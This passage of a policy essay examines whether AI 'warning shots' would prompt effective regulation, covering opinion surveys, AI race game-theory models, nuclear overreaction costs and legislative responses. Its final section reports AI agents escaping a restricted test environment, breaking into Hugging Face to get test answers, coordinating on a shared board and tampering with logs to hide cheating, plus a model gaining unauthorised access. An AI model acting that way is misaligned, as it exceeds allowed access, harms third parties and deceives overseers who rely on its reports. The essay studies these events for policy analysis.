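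The researchers also doubt that a pandemic would produce a backlash. People already expect AI to speed up medicine, and AI would probably help with the response. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that AI companies might say the real risk was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must now rush to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Governments might also focus on preparing for the next pandemic, partly with AI tools that monitor orders for synthetic DNA.

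Whether this counts as failure depends on the goal. The researchers want frontier development to stop, so they need people to turn against it. Someone more worried about terrorists than about loss of control could consider mandatory screening of DNA orders a great success, even if AI companies carried on as before.

### An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

An attack on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI than a pandemic, but less likely to surprise people. The researchers consider such an attack likely because, even without AI agents, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. In 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation in which an AI agent had done most of the work. A severe attack is not certain, because defenders may get early access to strong models and fix flaws first. But the tools already exist, and an attack could come in time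 to serve as a warning.

How visceral an attack feels depends mostly on how much it disrupts daily life. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 did not breach the systems that controlled the pipeline, but Americans remember the queues for petrol and the panic buying. The attacks on Ukraine's grid were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. A ten-day blackout would easily be visceral enough.

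A blackout would be sudden, but it might not surprise people if years of smaller attacks had made them used to the idea. In a Gallup poll that Semafor reported in October 2025, nearly nine in ten American adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years. The researchers conclude that an attack would have to do exceptional damage, or reveal an unexpected ability, to change many minds. This may be too pessimistic, because someone who expects an attack within 20 years can still be shocked when it happens, and will probably be quicker to suspect AI.

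Investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by its speed, as they did after a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The researchers also think attackers will almost certainly use AI in the next attack on infrastructure. But if attackers use AI every time, people may start to see it as an ordinary tool and stop treating its use as news.

If AI agents act without orders, their developer will hold most of the evidence about why. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of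 the agents' activity logs. OpenAI also gave outside investigators only six days on site and no access to the model largely responsible. People could therefore know that AI had carried out the attack but be unable to check OpenAI's explanation.

The researchers expect the backlash after an infrastructure attack to lead to demand for better defences. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 operation, it argued that the abilities that made its model useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. If a foreign government had ordered the attack, people would probably be angry at that government. But the researchers think this could change if attacks became so disruptive that people stopped believing AI could defend them.

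A malfunction could produce more backlash than an attack. In the January blackout, there is no enemy to blame, so it would be harder to argue that the country needs more powerful AI to protect itself.

The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Their cases support this, but they leave the event closest to their main fear, an AI system escaping human control, for later work. Some people who discuss warning shots online think that catching an AI copying itself out of a company's computers would convince many doubters, because it would be hard to explain as anything but an attempt to escape. But an AI able to do this might also be able to avoid detection.

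### What people say would change their minds

Gwern complained that people do not say in advance what would convince them. In April and May 2023, forecasting researchers asked 22 people to do so, as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The other half were concerned about AI and had expertise in the subject.

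Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

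They also estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and what they would think of the larger danger if each one did. The table gives the median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI disaster | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
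| Two AI disasters, the second larger (ten minutes' thought) | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| Two AI disasters, the second larger (an hour's thought) | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

A single disaster had to cause more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. In the pair of disasters, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage.

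The events the sceptics were asked about could meet the definition through damage alone, without killing anybody. This weakens the case of pessimists about warning shots, who cite the sceptics' answers as evidence that even 100,000 deaths would hardly move them. The sceptics' estimate after two disasters was also 13 times their starting figure of 0.1 per cent. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same at 1 per cent as at 25 per cent. A disaster could therefore persuade a sceptic to support strict rules without making them expect extinction.

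The participants also disagreed about what the disasters would mean. Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. A sceptic who goes from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent is using a factor of about 13. The same factor would raise a concerned participant's estimate from 25 per cent to about 81 per cent. After an hour's thought, however, the median concerned participant gave 17 per cent, lower than before.

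One possible reason is that some of them expected such disasters to bring a strong response. Their individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent, so the median is a poor summary of their views. The sceptic's estimate would have to be multiplied by about 333 to reach 25 per cent.

Participants' opinions also depended heavily on whom they trusted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that each group would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. If respected superforecasters became worried, the sceptics would too, but the median sceptic would not be affected at all if AI safety researchers changed their minds. One reader of the results counted this against the concerned group, writing that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong.

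The study is only weak evidence of how people would react to a real disaster. The sample was tiny, and the participants had thought about AI for far longer than most voters or legislators ever will. The questions also left little room to dispute AI's role, since an event counted only if more than 80 per cent of a panel agreed that recent AI had made it possible. And people may misjudge what will change their minds. The concerned participants often did not expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but three of the six who became less worried during the study said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI.

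### Getting used to it

A series of small events may persuade people less than one large event would. Microsoft patched Sydney's threats as a bug, while users set them to music and shared them as jokes. By 2024, some newer models could imitate Sydney because they had learned about the persona from the internet. Gwern thinks that by then people could no longer take such behaviour seriously as a warning, although no one had fixed the underlying problem.

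Armed robots have become familiar in much the same way. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to machines, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned vehicles. The news media covered these events mostly as defence industry developments, even though audiences had learned from films to find such scenes terrifying.

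Habituation can also mislead the people who run dangerous systems. Staff can tolerate a fault, see no harm come of it and gradually accept it as normal, which safety researchers call "normalisation of deviance". After an accident, investigators often find a long record of ignored warnings, which fits the experiments on near misses.

But repetition can also make people take a problem more seriously, as in Kingdon's account of crises that people at first dismiss as flukes. The difference may depend on whether someone connects the events in public. Customers will probably forget the faults if six utilities each report a minor one in an AI agent, but they may notice a trend if a regulator reports that the same agent has failed at all six, and that each failure was worse than the last.

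### Parties and the people they trust

Political parties could also interpret the same event differently, as they do after mass shootings. American opinion on AI has not yet settled along party lines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026 on whether people had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46 per cent.

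If people's views of AI follow their party this closely, a disaster could make one side more worried and the other more defensive. But 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in 2026. If an AI disaster happened soon, the parties would start out less divided on AI regulation than they are on guns.

People's response to a warning also depends on who gives it. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on small groups of conservatives and liberals. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and that liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Conservatives were also more worried about China, and some of the men feared that American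 rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

### Whether small events were enough in 2026

However, Krueger points out that concern about AI rose quickly in 2026 without a disaster. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains why even a limited incident might help. Governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger that has only been forecast, but after an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to a failure that has already happened.

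The second round of Engagious' focus groups supports this view. By then, more details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, and the firm replaced the company heads' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious found that this account had a sizeable effect. Catastrophic risks that participants in the first round had dismissed as speculation now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals, even though the attack had killed nobody.

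The groups were small, though, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not account for the whole effect. More importantly, most participants had not heard of the attack until the moderators told them about it, even though it had been public for weeks. Many were horrified once they understood it. This fits Elmore's view that an event needs people to explain it.

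National surveys confirm that Americans became more negative about AI, but they do not show that incidents were the main cause. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already found more concern than excitement about AI, and seven in ten Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that young adults' views of AI had worsened the most, partly because of its effect on jobs.

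The Rutgers survey found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in 2026. It ran from 5 July to 1 August, so many people answered before the full extent of the Hugging Face attack was known. It also used volunteers from online panels, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population.

Much of this anger is about things other than catastrophe. Morning Consult found that people worried more about misinformation, jobs and privacy than about threats to civilisation. That may not stop a law from passing. Participants in Engagious' first round supported all six of the rules it tested, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A government could win support for strong rules after a blackout without persuading most voters that something worse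 might follow. But if voters cared mainly about jobs and electricity bills, it could satisfy them with rules that did little about the risk of losing control of AI.

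## Whether the response would reduce the larger danger

A moderate AI disaster could come early, persuade people that AI was to blame, and lead to strong laws without making the larger catastrophe less likely. It could even make that catastrophe more likely if governments concluded that they needed more powerful AI.

### Four kinds of response

After the ten-day January blackout, a government could respond in four ways:

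- Restraint on frontier AI: it stops companies from training more capable models until they can show that the models are safe. This reduces the larger danger directly, provided the rule covers every developer that could cause it.
- A narrow patch: it requires a switch that physically cuts AI agents off from grid equipment. Another such blackout becomes less likely, but companies go on developing more capable AI as before.
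- Investment in defence: it pays for spare transformers, safer control systems and AI that watches for intruders. Attacks do less damage, but AI companies gain a large new customer.
- Faster competition: it decides that the country with the strongest AI will be the safest, and funds a national programme to get ahead.

Most governments would probably combine these responses, and one can undermine another. For example, a visible patch may reassure the public enough that support for restraint fades. Defence could help a lot against terrorists with an engineered virus, but much less against loss of control over a system that nobody has built yet.

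### Sputnik and 11 September

The American response to Sputnik was fast, expensive and mostly competitive. NASA's *60 years ago* describes six weeks of Senate hearings on a supposed "missile gap", with 73 expert witnesses. President Eisenhower reluctantly sped up the long-range missile programme under public pressure, and much of the new money went to the Minuteman missile, according to the National Park Service. Congress also created a civilian space agency, and in September 1958 it passed a law to improve science and mathematics education (Peterson, 2019).

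The missile gap favored the United States, American Heritage notes. Eisenhower knew this, but the public did not. The American response to Sputnik did a lot for the country's science, but it did not reduce the danger that had frightened people, that a Soviet rocket could destroy an American city. Both countries went on to build far more missiles. Some strategists would reply that missiles in protected silos made a surprise attack less tempting, so the build-up may have made war less likely, though more destructive if it came.

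An AI disaster that people blamed on China could easily have a similar effect in the United States. American politicians already use the race with China to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

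A disaster could also show rivals how far ahead a developer is. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which a company's warning reaches both defenders and a competitor. The competitor believes the warning but also infers that it may be behind, so it sometimes speeds up.

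Ding nevertheless finds that such warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the company's only reward for giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. If the warnings did not reduce that risk, the company would not give them. This reasoning does not apply to a disaster, because nobody decides whether to have one based on its effect on rivals.

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was more mixed. Airlines had to install reinforced cockpit doors, a narrow measure but apparently a good one. In 2008, the researchers Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed marshals on flights cost about $180 million. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, although the official commission on the attacks later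 found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaeda on them.

Spending on biological defence may have created some new danger. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the US government spent billions of dollars on it, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that having more of these laboratories increased the overall risk. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters were sent by a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. The spending also paid for vaccines and treatments, so it may still have been worthwhile.

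### Whether defence needs the same AI

People who want to keep building more capable AI after an attack have a serious argument. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the finder wants to exploit it or fix it. Attackers will eventually get AI with this skill, because other companies and countries will build similar models and some will let anyone download theirs. If the most careful developers stop, defenders lose their chance to find the flaws first. Project Glasswing is an example of what such a head start can achieve.

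The argument is stronger for software than for biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, although the people responsible may not install it, as happened at Equifax. A new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and people can die in the meantime.

Defenders need better tools than attackers have, and a government can help by delaying a model's public release while hospitals and utilities use it to fix their systems. This doesn't require speeding up the whole industry, as people sometimes claim it does, and doing so would also give attackers better tools sooner. If the danger is loss of control, the AI that a government buys for defence may itself escape. A utility that lets a more capable agent run its network after the January blackout may be safer from hackers but more dependent on the agent.

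### What COVID-19 suggests

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that governments would choose well even after a very strong warning. In his 2022 essay *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he treated COVID-19 as a test case for AI. Early in 2021, he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to do everything they could to improve how governments handle biological risks. He thought that if they failed, they should not expect to do better with AI.

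Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. Restricting it should have been much easier than restricting AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments pay for much of the research, so they could stop funding it, and in Soares's view only a few researchers would have minded. AI has an enormous industry behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by late 2022, governments were nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, and the United States was still funding it.

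Soares thought the best reply was that people who worry about such risks had only recently begun advising governments and would be more senior by the next crisis. He had some sympathy for this argument but doubted that good advisers have much influence.

Readers of the essay objected that COVID-19 is only one case. One pointed out that governments acted forcefully after 11 September, fixed the Year 2000 computer bug before it did much harm, and helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Another reply was that governments can do a hard thing well and an easier thing badly, so there is still perhaps a 10 per cent chance that they will handle AI sensibly. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has.

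A reader with experience of public policy thought Soares had given up too early, because campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years. This is a fair criticism of his evidence, but it offers less reassurance about AI, because on the fast assumption the dangerous capability would arrive only 11 months after the blackout.

The evidence has also changed since he wrote. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. So the warning did eventually lead one country to restrict this research. But it took five years, the order did not stop privately funded work, and it came from an administration that believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory. A government that doubted this might have had less reason to act.

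### A race in which the danger cancels out

Soares blamed bad judgement, but a warning might fail even if every leader were perfectly rational. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are competing to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Five quantities determine what each can expect:

- V is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
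- π is the probability that it does.
- D is the loss that each state suffers if it does not.
- I is what the leader pays to build and deploy it.
- S is the follower's share of the gains, which Tan takes to be close to zero.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe would hurt both states no matter which of them caused it. A state deploys first if leading is better than following, so what matters is the difference between the two payoffs:

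Leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so the state will make the same choice whether the catastrophe would be bad or unimaginably bad.

For example, let V be 100, π 60 per cent, D 200, I 10 and S zero, in arbitrary units. The leader's expected payoff is 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −80. Deploying first is therefore better by 50, even though the leader expects a loss. If the January blackout convinces both states that D is 500, the leader's payoff falls to −150 and the follower's to −200, so deploying first is still better by 50.

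Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a state prefers leading to following whenever V is above about 17, but deployment is worth its own risks only when V is above 150. The warning raises the second threshold to 350 and leaves the first unchanged. The states behave as before, but deployment is now irrational for the two together over a wider range of V.

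Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs in some other way. One way is to make the leader liable by requiring a company or state to deposit a large sum before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it would not be cancelled out by an equal cost to the follower. Another is to share the gains, for example through a treaty that gives the follower part of the profits.

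A warning can also speed up the race to AGI. If each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has another reason to deploy first, which gets stronger as D increases. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Those most afraid of a catastrophe may then race hardest, because they trust nobody else to prevent it.

The table shows the example with these changes applied. A positive number means that deploying first is better, and a negative number means that holding back is better.

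| Situation | Before the warning (D = 200) | After the warning (D = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic race | +50 | +50 |
| Each state thinks its rival has only a 40% chance of success | +90 | +150 |
| The leader must pay 150 if its AGI fails | −10 | −10 |
| Both states share the gains equally | −10 | −10 |
| Waiting a year raises the chance of success to 80% | +10 | −50 |

Liability and sharing work equally well before and after the disaster, so the disaster would help only by persuading governments to adopt them, as Tan also says. But nobody can easily make a superpower pay a deposit. To close the suicide region completely, the deposit would also have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan accepts that no company or state could afford this. Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments.

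The last row, which is not part of Tan's result, shows how much that result depends on timing. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research, but compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose instead that the rival is a year behind and would use the year to make its AGI safer. Holding back now would then reduce the danger to everyone, so D no longer cancels. With these numbers, a state deploys if D is below 250 and waits if it is above, and the blackout would change its decision.

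The model also leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. In the example, each would then get zero, which is better than −30 or −80. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy anyway. That may be accurate, but a warning could change what a state expects its rival to do.

### If survival matters more than winning

Models that let both sides hold back give more hopeful results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either country chose the faster pace, both also lose c because of the danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up gets AGI first with probability x, which is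 below one half.

A country that speeds up while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent, the gain is 20. When both countries think c is 10, each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster convinces both that c is 30, neither wants to speed up as long as the other holds back. The danger affects the decision here because a country that speeds up can create it, whereas in Tan's race the danger exists whether or not a country speeds up.

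The warning still does not guarantee restraint. If either country expects the other to speed up, it does better by speeding up too, even when c is 30. Restraint also requires both countries to draw the same lesson from the disaster, which is less likely if only one of them suffered it.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. A country that builds AI while the other pauses gets either a win worth W or a catastrophe that does harm D. It prefers to pause too if the probability of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. A disaster that raised leaders' estimates from 5 to 15 per cent could therefore make a mutual pause stable in the first case, but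 in the second a pause would already have been stable.

It is hard to know which ratio real leaders have in mind. One reader of the essay argued that powerful people might hope AI would cure ageing, so they would weigh the risk against the certainty of dying without it. Such a leader might accept a gamble that most citizens would refuse.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from assumptions that supporters of a race usually share. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, an attempt to build it could provoke a war, and losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. States that put survival first should race only if they expect others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think inspections could solve it. But states can agree on the danger and still fail to agree on who disarms first, as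 happened with the Baruch Plan.

Profit alone might be enough to make companies slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leading firm pauses to let safety research catch up. At levels in between, they may do either. A warning that raised the firms' estimate of the risk could therefore move them from racing to pausing. The warning would be less effective if the firms could hide their progress, because each could build a lead before the other noticed.

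These models differ from Tan's mainly in what a player can expect if it stops. If it expects its rival to go ahead just as recklessly, more fear does little to change its behavior. Evidence that the rival is slowing down too might then do more than the disaster itself to make it stop.

### If one rule binds every developer

A government that can regulate AI companies doesn't have to rely on them to trust each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares AI companies that race with companies under a common rule. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. In the model's starting case, three companies racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,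 a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages.

| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule delays them by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together | 69 months | 6% |

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company, because its rivals slow down only partly. This gives companies a good reason to want a law even if they would not slow down on their own. It also means a disaster that shames one company into stopping may do little to reduce the larger danger.

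Gan's model is also a reason to worry about partial fixes. If a government made every company spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Because safer methods make speed less dangerous, the companies would race faster and lose some of the benefit. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

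The common rule in this model binds only companies in one country. If the United States adopted such a rule and China did not, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones might not. The country most willing to regulate may also have the most careful developers, in which case a national rule would slow them rather than their less careful rivals. How serious this is depends on how far behind the foreign companies are, and on whether they advance partly by copying American models. If they do, slowing American companies would slow the foreign ones too.

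### The cost of overreacting

Other critics fear that governments would do too much. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal on law and policy, warns that an AI disaster could stall a useful technology, as it says accidents stalled nuclear power. It cites estimates that reactor construction worldwide fell by 72 per cent after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. The article recommends testing and incident reporting now, so that a disaster does not lead to harsher rules later.

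Researchers have measured some of the harm from closing nuclear plants. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors soon after Fukushima and the last three in 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

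Japan's response to the Fukushima accident did harm partly by raising electricity prices. Every reactor eventually stopped, and the government estimated that replacement fuel cost an extra 3.6 trillion yen in the 2013 financial year. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

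Officials responding to a frightening accident caused these serious harms. Strict rules on AI could do similar harm, for example by delaying a drug or keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of hospitals. Patients who die because a treatment came late will not appear in any account of the disaster, so politicians may not notice these deaths.

People who favour restraint reply that the worst case for AI is far larger, because a reactor accident can ruin a region but cannot kill everyone. Even the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent. If such a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, a rule that halved the chance would save 4 million lives in expectation (0.0005 × 8 billion), far more than the number of lives lost because of the reactor closures in Germany and Japan.

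The calculation is only as reliable as the assumption that the rule would halve the danger. If a government responded to the January blackout by banning AI from hospitals but did not restrict frontier training, patients would be worse off and the larger danger would remain. Multiplying a huge harm by a small guessed probability can also justify almost any rule, including ones that make things worse. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero, as Philip Ball appears to, has no reason to accept even a small burden to reduce it.

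Germany and Japan also closed plants that people already relied on. A limit on training more capable models would leave hospitals and utilities with the AI they already have, so it would be more like deciding not to build new reactors. That decision can still lead to deaths, because the coal plants that the new reactors would have replaced keep running. The harm from a limit on AI would grow with each year it lasted, and a government that adopted the limit out of fear might find it hard to say when ending it would be safe.

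## What governments did after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, on their own. The breach did too little damage to count as a moderate AI disaster, but it is the nearest thing so far to a real test of these arguments. How governments and companies reacted is some evidence of what they would do after something worse.

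### The breach and its disclosure

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had relaxed their usual refusals to help with hacking, to find the limit of their abilities, and had put them in an environment with very restricted network access. The models escaped to the internet, worked out that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

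The scale became clear only in September, when Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Around 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter also testified that the agents spent days hiding that they had cheated, partly by trying to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

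The known harm was small. The agents copied test answers and got into four accounts on other services, using login details that were already exposed online. OpenAI found no sign of wider damage to those services. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm, so the breach was partly a near miss.

Anthropic had disclosed an earlier escape in April. An internal copy of its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have, which the company realised after the model emailed a researcher. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside OpenAI. The July breach was different because the agents broke into another company, which noticed them and told the public.

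### Why state law did not require disclosure

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose any of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. But according to Booth, an incident counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told him that with such a high threshold "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

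The California act also covers an AI that injures someone after its developer loses control of it, and one that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so the injury clause does not apply. The deception clause might cover agents that tampered with logs, but a company could easily argue that cheating on a test did not make a catastrophe more likely. New York's act was not due to take effect until January 2027.

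Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was glad that OpenAI had disclosed the breach but wrote that "the law shouldn't give them a choice". He said the version of the act that the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to report the breach, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed.

With a threshold this high, the state hears about an incident only when it has caused a disaster or come very close, so the law is nearly useless for learning from near misses. Ortega's proposed incident regime has no damage threshold, but it would probably not have covered this breach either, because it excludes companies' internal tests. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey worried that nobody knew how many such incidents companies had not disclosed.

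### The first bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wrote the bill, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored it, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require makers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

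The bill left a federal cybersecurity agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it would cover. Those decisions would be hard, and companies would fight over them. The bill would still count as a strong rule, because it would let the government turn off a frontier model.

California's legislature had already passed a kill switch requirement in 2024 as part of a bill called SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The earlier requirement helps explain how a bill with two levels of fines could appear within two days, much as Kingdon's model would predict.

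In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to use the breach to change the FRONTIER Act, a broader House bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted to add wording on how companies contain their models, and wanted a committee to meet in September to amend and approve the bill. This is perhaps the clearest case of a legislator drawing a specific lesson from the event, since containment was what had failed.

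### A resignation and more incidents

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his announcement went viral and that, the next day, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a security test. Over the month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed more systems, including, in OpenAI's case, American and Australian government websites.

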